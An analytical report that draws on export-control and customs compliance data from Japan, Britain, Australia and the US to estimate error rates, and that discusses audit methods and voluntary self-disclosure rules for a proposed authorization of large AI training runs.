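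How a violation came to light depended heavily on whether the firm had a compliance programme on file.

| Who found the violation, fiscal 2024 | Firms with a programme | Firms without one | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm itself | 61% | 17% | 30% |
| Another company | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| METI | 9% | 2% | 4% |
| Customs | 21% | 74% | 59% |

METI treats the first two rows as voluntary reports, which puts the voluntary share at 70% for firms with a programme and 24% for the rest. A year earlier the figures were 73% and 36%. METI takes the high share of self-discovery as a sign of how much internal audits matter. That is plausible, but firms that adopt a programme may already have been more careful. The table also leaves out undiscovered violations, which will tend to be more common at firms without internal audits.

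In 69% of cases, METI was satisfied with a report explaining the cause and promising to prevent a repeat, an outcome it reserves for minor violations. It also gave 26% of firms an oral caution and 5% a strict written one. METI issued no formal warnings or administrative sanctions, although its guide to these reviews, *安全保障貿易に関する無許可輸出等の事後審査について*, lists export bans of up to three years among the possible sanctions. In fiscal 2023, 3% of cases ended in a warning and 79% in a report alone.

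Intentional violations were a small share of the cases METI saw, but they are probably a larger share of all violations, because an exporter that lies skilfully about what it ships is harder to find than one that never classified its goods.

### Misclassification at customs

Importers also classify their own goods, choosing a tariff code for each product that determines the duty. Customs authorities check many more of these declarations than export inspectors check licences, and at least one authority chooses which ones to check at random.

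*Report 2—Customs Duties*, a 2017 audit by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, reported that importers had misclassified about 20% of the goods the border agency verified. In targeted checks in 2015–16, the agency identified C$42 million in underpayments, about half of it due to misclassification. According to a committee report on the House of Commons of Canada website, the 20% rate covers 15 years of checks, some random and some aimed at imports the agency considered high-risk. The rate is therefore likely higher than the rate for all imports. The audit office told a parliamentary hearing, recorded on openparliament.ca, that it did not think it had any information on which goods accounted for the errors.

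Error rates can be much higher when officials target their checks. In a second round of Canadian checks on one type of product, officials found errors in 13 of the 17 cases they closed (76%), according to A & Customs Brokers' *Trade Compliance Verifications* (2017). They had chosen that product for a second round after finding errors in eight of ten cases in the first.

Australia's Compliance Monitoring Program offers a better measure. It randomly selects lines from import declarations, each covering one type of goods, and compares them with the commercial documents. The Australian Border Force's *Goods Compliance Update December 2025* (2025) reports that officers checked 6,434 lines in the year to June 2025 and found at least one error in 32% of them. Only 444 of the errors concerned tariff classification, equal to about 7% of the number of lines checked. The agency's *Goods Compliance Update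 June 2026* (2026) reports that 28.6% of the 4,991 lines checked in the following nine months had an error. The 210 classification errors in that period equaled about 4% of the number of lines.

The sample omits lines worth A$1,000 or less, tobacco and other goods subject to special duties, and several other kinds of import. For the year to June 2024, the agency reported a 30% error rate, but its own counts, 1,703 faulty lines out of 6,493, give 26%. It recorded only 117 classification errors that year, just under 2% of lines, and did not explain why the number nearly quadrupled a year later. Random selection avoids bias in choosing lines, but officers still judge what counts as an error, and their judgments may vary from year to year.

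The United States has also run a statistical programme, which the Department of Homeland Security described in its fiscal 2011 financial report as a way to determine how far commercial imports complied with trade law. More recently, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Updates Customs Enforcement Statistics* reports that Customs completed 465 audits and issued 2,432 trade penalties in fiscal 2025. No one can calculate an error rate from these totals without knowing how auditors chose the importers and how many they cleared.

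Nothing comparable to the Australian sample exists for exports. The Australian Border Force used to check a small sample of export declarations but has suspended the work, according to *Compliance Monitoring & Reporting Clarifications* (2026) by Freight & Trade Alliance, an industry body. The agency told the alliance that none of the nine countries it had consulted ran an equivalent sampling programme.

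### Why a failure rate is not an error rate

Inspectors prefer to go where they expect trouble. In 2025 the British unit gave priority to targeted and intelligence-led audits and to sites it had not inspected for years. Suppose that an exporter with serious failings is *k* times as likely to be inspected as one without. If a share *q* of inspected exporters fail, the share among all exporters is:

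*r* = *q* / (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*))

A 24% failure rate among inspected exporters would imply a true rate of about 14% if inspectors were twice as likely to pick a failing exporter as a compliant one, and about 10% if they were three times as likely. No authority publishes this ratio. First-time checks may be less selective than other checks, because the unit aims to contact exporters soon after they first obtain or register for a licence. Inspections could also understate the failure rate, because an inspector who reviews only a sample of the records can miss an error.

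A firm's grade also depends on how many decisions it makes. If an exporter has a chance *e* of misjudging each shipment, independently of the others, its chance of at least one error in *n* shipments is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. A failure rate of 24% could arise from an error rate of about 5% over five shipments or about 0.6% over fifty. In practice the errors are not independent, because a firm that misclassifies a product will usually repeat the mistake with every shipment of it. One bad decision may then cause dozens of unlawful exports, so counting shipments would overstate how often the firm misjudged.

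Classification errors made up 52% of known violations in Japan, but the data don't include the total number of classifications, so they can't be used to calculate how often exporters classify items wrongly. If METI's 80 cases included about 42 classification errors, these could have come from ten thousand classifications or ten million. Counts of violations that firms report themselves, such as the 267 voluntary disclosures that British exporters made in 2025, also lack this total.

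The errors also vary in seriousness. Nearly a third of the Australian lines contained a mistake, but the agency estimated the resulting loss of revenue at under 5%, because many of the mistakes concerned details such as delivery addresses and dates. METI describes exporters that held a valid bulk licence but declared the goods to customs as uncontrolled. They broke customs law, although their licence allowed the export. Others erred on the cautious side, using a bulk licence for small consignments that needed no licence.

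### The Environment Agency's 97%

A compliance figure can also mislead because of how an authority counts the firms it never visited. For more than a decade, England's Environment Agency reported that at least 97% of the waste and industrial sites it regulated complied with their permits. The Office for Environmental Protection, the government's environmental watchdog, concluded in *A Review of Environment Agency Inspections in the Waste Operations and Installations* (2026) that the figure was unreliable.

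The agency grades sites from A to F and counted A, B and C as compliant. In 2022 it did not inspect 29% of its sites and automatically placed them all in band A. It also counted band C as compliant, although its own guidance said that sites in that band "must improve in order to achieve permit compliance". The watchdog judged that the agency could be confident of compliance at only around 64% of sites, but stressed that the rest were not necessarily breaking the rules. If the inspection results were accurate, the true compliance rate could be anywhere between 64% (every uninspected site at fault) and 93% (none at fault).

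The watchdog also examined reports on band A sites that inspectors had visited in 2022 without finding any breach. It found that 28% of the reports largely ignored the agency's guidance or contained significant legal or technical errors. Among desk-based inspections of well-rated sites, 57% gave little assurance that the site was performing well. The agency replied that many of the findings rested on historical data and that major reforms were under way, according to *Environment Agency responds to OEP inspection concerns* (2026), an article on the trade news site letsrecycle.com. The data do end in 2022, but the reply doesn't make the 97% figure reliable for the years it described.

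The British export figures could be misused in the same way. Of the 78 new exporters inspected in 2025, 33% were fully compliant. Counting those with minor errors as compliant raises the figure to 55%, and counting the "not fully compliant" as well raises it to 76%. If there were 1,000 new licence holders and officials also assumed that all those they had not visited were compliant, they could report a rate of 98% from the same 78 inspections. To their credit, officials publish the four grades separately, with the number of exporters in each.

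### The range the data support

A regulator planning a general authorization for AI training could reasonably expect between one in ten and one in four new users to have serious failings. The lower figure is close to the Japanese result, and to the British result after a strong correction for targeting. The upper figure is the British result for 2025 without that correction, and sampling error alone could raise it to about one in three. Japan's 2% in fiscal 2022 is well below this range, but it reflects one serious finding among 54 firms, most of which would already have had compliance programmes. Lesser failings would be far more common. In Britain, 45% of new exporters fell into the two lowest grades, and in Japan, 78% of inspected firms had something to correct.

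The only random samples of individual classification decisions are Australia's, and they suggest an error rate of roughly 2% to 7%. They cover tariff codes on imports, which customs brokers assign every day, so a developer classifying its first training run could do considerably worse. The share of exports that went ahead when officials would have refused a licence is probably much smaller than any of these rates, but no authority has measured it.

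## How audits find errors that nobody reports

The developer in the earlier example recorded 9 × 10^23 FLOP of pre-training but left out the 2 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning that put its run over the limit of 10^24. If nobody at the company notices the error, or somebody notices and doesn't report it, an auditor can find it only by comparing the company's account with evidence that the company cannot easily change.

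*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the auditor's task into confirming that the declared computing happened as described and confirming that no undeclared computing took place. A check that works well for the first part may be useless for the second. The paper considers verification between rival states. A national regulator would have an easier job, since it could enter a company's premises and demand documents.

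### Records and what to compare them with

No law yet prescribes the records for such an audit, but the checks that researchers have proposed would require at least these.

| Record the developer keeps | What the auditor compares it with |
|---|---|
| Compute estimate, with its assumptions and any exemption claimed | The conditions of the authorization and the final compute total |
| Log of every job on the chips, with the hours used | Cloud bills, or a count of the chips at the developer's own site |
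| Power readings | The power that the declared work should have needed |
| Training code, settings and the order of the data | The result of running part of the job again |
| Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | The repeated run and the finished model |

Chip-hours are the simplest place to start. An Nvidia H100 working at its full 16-bit speed performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run needs at least 281,000 chip-hours to reach 10^24 FLOP. An auditor who confirms that a 16-bit run used fewer can clear it without seeing any code. The pre-training in the example took about 632,000 chip-hours, too many to clear it this way.

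The auditor therefore needs evidence of utilisation as well. H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these the weakest of three metering designs against a dishonest developer, because engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them. The counters may still be good enough to catch an honest mistake.

The missing reinforcement learning would be easier to find. At 40% utilisation it takes about 140,000 chip-hours, so a cloud bill would show 772,000 chip-hours where the developer had declared 632,000. If the developer had recorded those hours under another project, the auditor would have to examine that project too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also proposes compute accounting, which would extend this check to all computation in the developer's data centres.

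An audit can miss the reinforcement learning even if it leaves only a small share of chip-hours unexplained. A data centre with 4,096 chips provides about 2.9 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the auditor can account for 95% of them, the remaining 147,000 are still enough to run the reinforcement learning.

Power readings are less precise. Data centres already meter their electricity, and a high reading when the log lists the chips as idle would need explaining. But other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, can draw power similarly, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) shows that a power meter can only give a range for the amount of hidden compute. Its measurements come from one device, whereas a data centre has many devices sharing power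 and cooling. Baker and colleagues consider external sensors suitable mainly where a small undeclared share of compute would do little harm. A regulator could use them to look for a large secret run, but they would be poorly suited to checking whether a declared run was 10% over the limit.

### Running part of the job again

Nobody can check a training run by repeating all of it and comparing the results, because two honest runs from different random starting points produce different weights. A short stretch that starts from a saved checkpoint is much more predictable. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this predictability to verify scientific work.

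The developer divides its training run into short segments. For each one, it saves the weights at the start and end, the internal state of the training algorithm, and a list of the data used. At regular intervals, it computes a cryptographic fingerprint of these files and posts it to a shared ledger. If the files were changed later, they would no longer match the fingerprint. The verifier picks segments at random only after the fingerprints are posted, so the developer cannot prepare the ones that will be checked. For each segment it picks, the verifier loads the starting weights, repeats the steps on the same data, and compares the resulting weights with those the developer saved.

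The two sets of weights will rarely match exactly. *OVIG* (2026), a related design, attributes the small differences between honest runs to hardware, software and the order in which chips add numbers. The verifier must therefore set a tolerance wide enough to allow for these differences but too narrow for a forged segment to pass.

If a developer has fabricated a share *s* of the segments and the verifier repeats *k* of them, the chance of drawing at least one fabricated segment is:

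1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

If a tenth of the log is fabricated, checking 29 segments gives a 95% chance of catching the forgery. The number of segments needed does not depend on the length of the run, which makes the method attractive for large models. In the example, repeating 1% of the pre-training would take about 6,300 chip-hours, or four days on 64 chips.

Nguyen and colleagues tested only very small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Their complete system also screens each run for unusual statistics, which requires the verifier to train its own reference model. Mostly because of that model, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the original model once. This would hardly be practical for a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP. A regulator could drop the statistical screening and lose little accuracy, since most of the system's accuracy came from the repeated segments, and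 fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics looked as normal as honest ones.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tested a similar idea on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The software records a signed fingerprint of the model at every training step, reruns a random selection of steps, and checks that the finished model belongs to the recorded sequence. In the example, this final check would expose the missing reinforcement learning, because the released model would not match the last checkpoint from pre-training. The method assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the signing software, which runs on the developer's own machines.

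Repeating a segment of training can confirm the size of the model and the amount of data per step, and so most of the compute calculation. It cannot provide evidence about a second model that the developer trained elsewhere and never declared, or settle whether an exemption for medical technology covers a general language model. An auditor would have to read internal plans and interview staff to answer questions of purpose. Baker and colleagues report that OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and a group that large would struggle to keep a false story consistent. However, they caution that a developer could restrict a violation to a few trusted people.

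Repeating a run also requires access to code and weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart consider this a major drawback and suggest doing the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak.

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Earliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | The most compute the run could have used | Actual utilisation, or work on undeclared chips | When the run ends |
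| Power readings | Whether the chips were busy | The exact compute, or the type of work | During the run |
| Repeated segments | Whether the declared training took place as described | Undeclared runs, or the meaning of an exemption | A few days after selection |
| Finished model against last checkpoint | Whether the model had further training | Whether other models exist | When the auditor receives the model |
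| Interviews | The purpose of the run, and work missing from the log | Anything the staff conceal or do not know | When staff are available |

These times assume that the auditor starts immediately. If the regulator chose which runs to audit once a year, a run that ended in January could wait almost twelve months for its first check.

### What a random sample finds

Suppose developers carry out 200 runs a year under the authorization and misclassify 20 of them, or 10%. The regulator audits 50 runs chosen at random. On average these include five of the misclassified runs, and if auditors recognise 80% of the errors in front of them, they find four. The other 16 go undetected. The detection probability for a single misclassified run is the chance of an audit times the chance that the auditor spots the error:

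0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2

A developer that misclassifies repeatedly is more likely to be caught. If it has five misclassified runs and each is drawn independently, its chance of being caught at least once is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If the regulator instead selected a quarter of the developers and audited all their runs, the same developer would have only about a 25% chance of being caught, although auditors would probably find four of its five errors at once if it were selected. Both methods find the same number of errors on average, but sampling by run catches more of the repeat offenders. Auditors learn more about each company they audit when they sample by developer.

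The 80% is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often auditors would recognise a misclassified training run. Auditors would also raise some false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues' system rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of model. At that rate, auditors would wrongly flag about two of the 45 correctly classified runs in the sample, in addition to the four real errors they found, so the regulator would need to investigate further before penalising anyone.

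A small sample also gives only a rough idea of how common errors are. Four errors in 50 audits is a rate of 8%, but the formula used above for the British inspections gives a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 19%. Even 60 clean random audits in a row are compatible with an error rate of about 5%. If a share *r* of all runs were misclassified and auditors never missed an error, the chance of that result would be (1 − *r*)^60, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 4.9%. If auditors miss a fifth of the errors, the compatible error rate rises to about 6%.

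### Random and targeted selection

A regulator can find more errors by looking where they are likely. Warning signs might include an estimate just below the limit, a claimed exemption, a first-time user or a change of plan during training. Suppose 50 of the 200 runs show these signs, including 12 of the 20 misclassified ones, and the other eight are scattered among the remaining 150.

| How the regulator uses 50 audits | Errors found in the 50 riskier runs | Errors found in the other 150 | Total | Detection probability in the other 150 |
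|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 20% |
| All on the riskier runs | 9.6 | 0 | 9.6 | 0% |
| 40 on the riskier runs, 10 at random from the rest | 7.7 | 0.4 | 8.1 | 5% |

Targeting more than doubles the number of errors that audits find, but a developer that learns the warning signs can avoid them, for example by reporting a lower estimate, or by no longer claiming an exemption and describing the work differently. If the regulator never audits runs that appear low-risk, it will miss that developer's errors.

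A regulator also cannot learn the overall error rate from targeted audits alone, for the same reason that the British and Japanese inspection results were hard to interpret. It cannot tell whether its warning signs work, either. If random audits found as many errors among runs it considered safe as among those it considered risky, it would know to change its criteria. The third plan in the table keeps most of the benefit of targeting and gives every run some chance of an audit, but with only ten random audits a year, the regulator would need six years to collect 60.

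### What the US inspector general found

American officials monitor exports partly through end-use checks, in which an officer visits the foreign buyer to confirm who it is, where the goods are and how it uses them. These visits test the exporter's judgment about the customer and destination more than its classification of the product. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, 54 before a licence decision and 1,786 after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, and many more exports needed no application.

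The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that in fiscal 2024 the bureau selected for a check 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or about one in 10,000. Even if the bureau had used all 1,786 of its later post-shipment checks on those exports, it would have reached only one in 1,000.

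The bureau has objected to such comparisons, arguing that most US exports fall outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, pose too little risk to justify a visit. The share of sensitive goods that officers check must therefore be higher than these figures suggest, but that does not excuse the bureau's failure to finish the checks it had chosen to make. Of 642 post-shipment checks approved for China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open when the inspector general reviewed them. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year, although staff were supposed to submit results to a supervisor within 10 days, or within five if there was a problem. Managers learned of the backlog from the audit. The bureau disputed the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate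 but accepted both recommendations.

An earlier audit examined a licence exception that is closer to a general authorization. The Strategic Trade Authorization lets exporters send certain goods to 44 countries without a licence, and the government's filing system was meant to reject any other destination. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020) found nine exports to ineligible countries that had passed through a faulty filter in late 2017. An analyst at the bureau reported two of them that November, but the fault lasted until late February 2018. Four of the nine were already part of enforcement cases, and three led to new investigations only after the inspector general pointed them out.

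A registry of AI training runs should have an automatic filter, because one is cheap and can check every filing. The filter could reject a declared estimate above the limit, but it could not detect a false estimate below the limit. The American case also shows that officials need another way to notice when the filter breaks.

The 2020 audit also found that officials did not routinely check unlicensed exports against the government's lists of restricted buyers, though they did for licensed ones. The exports that depended most on the exporter's own judgment therefore received less scrutiny. The inspector general's own search produced more than 1,300 possible matches, most of them probably false. The bureau examined 40 and found one potential violation, which it already knew about.

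The choice of shipments to check was also haphazard. For the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which concerned Russia and Belarus, auditors interviewed the eight specialists who chose the shipments. None had carried out a risk assessment, and most did not know or use the bureau's main targeting guidance. One searched the past 12 months of transactions, while another went back five years. They worked largely by hand through millions of records, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

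The bureau replied that nearly 20% of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus had unfavorable results, which it took as evidence that the checks worked. Only 38 checks (6%) found signs of a violation. Officers could not complete the other 94 checks counted as unfavorable, perhaps because they could not find the company or it refused to cooperate. Without a random sample for comparison, nobody can tell whether the specialists chose better than chance.

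Staff initially opened no investigative lead for seven of the 38 adverse findings. If an AI regulator failed to follow up on the same share of its findings, the detection probability of 0.2 calculated above would fall to about 0.16 in practice. The penalty needed to deter violations depends on that probability, so a regulator that overstates it will set its penalties too low.

An AI regulator might audit a much larger share of activity than the bureau does, because large training runs are far rarer than exports. Fifty audits would cover a quarter of 200 runs. The regulator would still need staff to finish those audits and act on the results.

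### Auditing a run before it ends

Export enforcement is slow even after officials have found a problem. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General reports that the bureau generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. In 2020, the office noted that proceedings over an export violation generally must start within five years. It also found that staff had entered the results of some overseas visits into the case system 463 days after the trip. Similar delays in AI enforcement would leave a developer free to use or release a restricted model for years before anyone ruled on it.

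A regulator could shorten the delay by checking some runs while they are in progress. In the example, pre-training would pass 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 80% of the limit, after about 23 days. If the developer went straight on to reinforcement learning at the same pace, it would cross the limit almost six days later. If the cloud company warned an auditor at the 80% mark, the auditor could use that time to ask what else the developer planned. The developer could then stop, or apply for an individual licence, before breaking any rule.

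The same checking methods would work during a training run. In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, developers already post fingerprints at the end of each pass through the data. A large language model may be trained on most of its data only once, so its developer would have to post them more often. The auditor could choose segments to check after each posting but should not announce a fixed number of checks in advance, because after the last one the developer would know that the rest of the run would not be checked.

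Continuous records would slow training somewhat. Liu and Sharma's system increased the training time of their 2-billion-parameter model by up to 19%. At that rate, the example's 25.7 days of pre-training would become almost 31, though nobody has tested the system on a model that large. Live checks also give auditors access to a model before it is finished, when a leak might do the developer the most commercial damage.

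If every developer had to wait for an auditor's approval at the 80% mark, the general authorization would become an individual licence issued late. The regulator could avoid this by checking only some runs, mostly those with estimates close to the limit, and letting training continue during the check. It would still need audits after training, because a developer can resume work on a finished model at any time.

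## How voluntary self-disclosure works and what it earns

In the earlier example, auditors who checked a quarter of all runs at random missed 16 of the 20 errors. The developers are better placed to find those, because their engineers may recheck an old log or notice that an estimate left out a stage of training. A voluntary self-disclosure scheme gives developers a reason to report what they find.

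The US voluntary self-disclosure scheme for exports controlled by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has existed since at least 1996, and BIS last revised it in September 2024. BIS's *§ 764.5 Voluntary self-disclosure* sets out the current procedure.

### From the first notice to the full account

Suppose an exporter discovers on 1 March that it misclassified a sensor and has been shipping it abroad without a licence for three years. It should notify the bureau's Office of Export Enforcement as soon as possible. An email is enough if it names a contact person and briefly describes the suspected violations. If a shipment has just left and someone could still keep it from the wrong buyer, the exporter can contact the office directly and put the notice in writing later.

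The exporter then has 180 days, in this case until 28 August, to submit a full account. The bureau recommends that the exporter review the past five years of exports. The account should explain what the violations were, how they happened and who was involved, and give the classification, quantity and value of the goods. The exporter attaches copies of licences, invoices and internal messages. A company official must certify that the account is true to the best of their knowledge, and a false statement in a disclosure is itself a violation.

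The first notice protects the exporter while it investigates. If the review turns up a second misclassified product in June, the bureau also treats that violation as disclosed on 1 March, as long as the full account arrives on time. Violations left out of the account earn no credit, which gives the exporter a reason to search thoroughly. Missing the deadline can reduce or eliminate the credit, but it is not a further violation. The exporter may ask for more time before the deadline passes, and officials may agree only if the exporter suspends the statute of limitations, the legal time limit for bringing a case.

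Disclosure also restricts what the exporter can do with the goods. US rules forbid anyone to sell, use or service an item while knowing that its export was unlawful, and reporting the violation shows that the company knows. It needs permission to repair the sensors for its customer, but only has to notify the office to bring them back to the United States. An AI regulator would need a similar rule for finished models, because otherwise a developer could disclose an unlawful training run and keep selling access to the model.

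### What counts as voluntary

A disclosure earns credit only if the office receives it before any US government agency has both learned substantially the same information from another source and begun an investigation or inquiry into it. A tip that no official has read therefore doesn't disqualify the exporter, but the exporter can't know whether anyone has read it.

On this wording, an exporter that receives notice of a routine audit can apparently still disclose an error that the auditors have not yet found. This helps the auditors, who may learn of the error before they review any files, but it also lets a company stay silent for years and disclose only when an audit is about to start. A regulator that wanted earlier disclosures could stop treating them as voluntary once it announced an audit.

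Whoever makes the disclosure must do so with senior management's full knowledge and authorization. An engineer who writes to the office without that authorization has provided a tip, and if the tip leads officials to open an inquiry, the company's own disclosure may come too late. Managers who hear of a problem from their staff therefore have a reason to act quickly.

The word "voluntary" is slightly misleading. Part 764 of BIS's regulations requires anyone who has made a statement to the bureau to report promptly if they learn that a material fact differs from what they stated. An exporter that wrongly stated in a shipping declaration that no licence was needed may arguably have to correct it, even if it isn't seeking the penalty discount.

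### Minor violations

Minor or technical violations, meaning those without any aggravating factor, have a separate track. The aggravating factors are wilful or reckless conduct, awareness of the conduct (especially among managers), harm to the purposes of the controls, and deliberate failure to disclose. Minor violations include immaterial mistakes in export filings, records lost in a flood, and use of the wrong licence exception when another was available.

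A short description is enough for these violations. A company can list a quarter's worth of them in one spreadsheet, and the office generally replies within 60 days, either taking no action or sending a warning letter. An exporter that is unsure which track applies should use the one for significant violations.

An honest misclassification can end up on either track. Two exporters might misclassify the same sensor in the same way, with one selling it to a car factory and the other to a weapons laboratory. The second exporter was no more careless, but officials would probably count the harm as an aggravating factor and investigate.

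One misclassification can also produce several violations. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, BIS's penalty guidelines, describes an exporter that commits three with a single shipment by exporting without a licence, stating the wrong classification in its filing, and claiming there that no licence is needed. Officials generally charge only one violation per export. They also consider whether a long series of violations came from one inadvertent error. Without a similar rule, a developer that used a faulty spreadsheet for 30 training runs might look like a habitual offender.

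### The penalty table

According to the guidelines, many violations are isolated and result from carelessness or a good-faith misreading of the rules. Officials frequently close such cases with a letter if there are no aggravating factors. When they want a fine, they start from a base penalty that depends on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether the case is "egregious" (particularly serious), which they judge mainly by intent, awareness and harm.

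The statutory maximum penalty for each violation is twice the transaction's value or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was about $374,000 in February 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026).

| Type of case | Highest base penalty | For a $50,000 sale | For a $10 million sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed, not egregious | Half the transaction value | $25,000 | $5 million |
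| Not disclosed, not egregious | The transaction value | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Disclosed, egregious | Half the statutory maximum | $187,000 | $10 million |
| Not disclosed, egregious | The statutory maximum | $374,000 | $20 million |

For a large sale, disclosure halves the penalty ceiling and a finding of egregiousness doubles it. A company that discloses an egregious violation therefore faces the same ceiling as one that officials catch making an ordinary mistake. For the small sale, a finding of egregiousness matters far more than disclosure because it multiplies the ceiling by more than seven.

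All these figures are upper limits. Officials can choose a lower base and then adjust it in either direction. They can reduce the penalty if the company has a good compliance programme, promptly fixes a bad one, or has evidence that the government would have granted a licence. The guidelines give no percentages for these adjustments and apply only to settlements. A company that fights the case usually faces a higher penalty.

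### What the 2024 rule changed

Before September 2024, the guidelines capped the base penalty in non-egregious cases at $125,000 for a violation the company disclosed and $250,000 for one it did not. BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), the rule that removed these caps, gives the example of a $100 million transaction, for which a company that disclosed could pay at most $125,000. Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement, complained that the $250,000 cap applied even to a billion-dollar transaction (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

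The old caps also made disclosure nearly worthless for large sales. On a $100 million sale, it lowered the penalty ceiling by only $125,000, perhaps less than the cost of reviewing five years of exports. Under the new rule, the ceilings for the same sale are $50 million with disclosure and $100 million without, so disclosure can save far more. But a company that discloses can also pay 400 times as much as before. Some small exporters did better under the new rule because the old guidelines rounded values up. An undisclosed sale of $100,000 used to have a base penalty of $170,000, and the ceiling is now $100,000.

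The bureau also removed the percentage ranges it had attached to some mitigating factors, such as a reduction of up to 25% for a first violation. It explained that companies had come to feel entitled to these reductions, even when other facts counted against them. The change gave officials more flexibility but removed one of the few figures companies could have used to predict a penalty.

A company that found a significant violation and deliberately chose not to disclose it used to lose only the discount. That choice is now an aggravating factor and can increase the penalty. The bureau argues that a company cannot limit the damage to national security alone, and that its silence prevents the government from doing so.

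This factor applies only to violations that the company has identified. A company that never checks its old classifications cannot deliberately withhold violations it hasn't found, so the factor might discourage some companies from checking. Under the guidelines, officials also consider whether the company had reason to know of the violation and how good its compliance programme was, which partly offsets this effect.

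The 2024 rule added a penalty without a fine for violations that did no serious harm to national security but are too serious for a warning letter. The company must improve its training or controls, and may lose its export privileges if it doesn't. A company that reports another's violation can also earn credit in a later case against itself, even an unrelated one. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Final Rule on Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) calls this credit unusual.

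### Other authorities

The State Department controls exports of military goods and technology. It gives a company that sends an incomplete first notice 60 calendar days to submit the full disclosure, according to guidance on a website of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). An exporter that gave notice on 1 March would have until 30 April, four months less than under the Commerce procedure. The State Department can also treat a failure to disclose as an aggravating factor, and it listed this factor first in a proposed charging letter (State Department, 2023).

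The State Department often suspends half of a large fine if the company spends that money on compliance. But in 2024 BIS stopped letting companies put part of a suspended penalty towards compliance improvements, on the grounds that they should pay for adequate controls anyway.

In the UK, exporters make voluntary disclosures to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax and customs authority. HMRC may respond with an educational visit, a warning letter or, in serious cases, a "compound settlement", in which the exporter pays a sum and HMRC does not refer the case to prosecutors. HMRC offers a settlement only when its investigators consider the case suitable for referral. If the exporter refuses, the case goes to the prosecutors.

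In March 2026 the US Justice Department, which handles criminal cases, adopted a more generous policy for companies that disclose and correct their failings and cooperate with prosecutors. Its national security prosecutors had previously presumed that such a company would receive a non-prosecution agreement and no criminal fine. They now presume that they will decline to prosecute at all, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*.

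*DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions for a declination. The company must disclose to the Justice Department itself, cooperate fully, correct the problem promptly, and have no aggravating circumstances that call for prosecution. Disclosing only to BIS generally does not qualify, although prosecutors can make an exception for a good-faith disclosure. An exporter that suspects some of its staff acted deliberately may therefore need to disclose to both agencies. A small company without specialist lawyers could easily miss this.

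### How many disclosures lead to a fine

The UK Government publishes the number of disclosures that HMRC receives and how it deals with them.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures received | 260 | 310 | 267 | 837 |
| Warning letters | 216 | 167 | 212 | 595 |
| No further action | 105 | 68 | 95 | 268 |
| Settlement offers | 9 | 14 | 4 | 27 |
| Total value of offers | £2.28 million | £5.07 million | £4.29 million | £11.64 million |

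The 2025 outcomes total 311, more than the 267 disclosures received that year, presumably because some concern disclosures from earlier years. Combining the three years is therefore safer. Of the 890 combined outcomes, 27 (3%) were settlement offers and 67% were warning letters. In the remaining 30%, HMRC took no further action because it found no offence, lacked evidence or could not attribute the offence to the exporter. Many British exporters apparently report problems that turn out not to be provable violations, which suggests they do not greatly fear the consequences.

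The few offers averaged about £250,000 in 2023 and more than £1 million in 2025, although with only four offers in 2025, one large case could account for most of that increase. HMRC's total for all compound settlements in 2025, £4,294,409.64, equals its total from voluntary disclosures, so every settlement it reported that year began with a disclosure. The only conviction recorded from 2023 to 2025 was that of EDM Limited, which exported military training equipment to Qatar and received an £80,000 penalty. These figures indicate that HMRC relies heavily on exporters to bring it the cases that end in large payments. They do not show that British exporters would do better to stay silent, because a conviction does damage beyond the fine and the cases may have differed greatly in value.

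The law firm Troutman reports that in the United States, nearly all disclosures to BIS have ended with no action or a warning letter. That would be similar to the British result, but Troutman relies on the bureau's general statements and gives no count. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* lists 455 warning letters and 53 administrative enforcement actions, with about $108 million in civil penalties. These totals include both cases that companies disclosed and cases that officials found, so they cannot be used to calculate how often disclosure leads to a fine. One $95 million penalty, against the software company Cadence Design Systems, accounts for most of the money.

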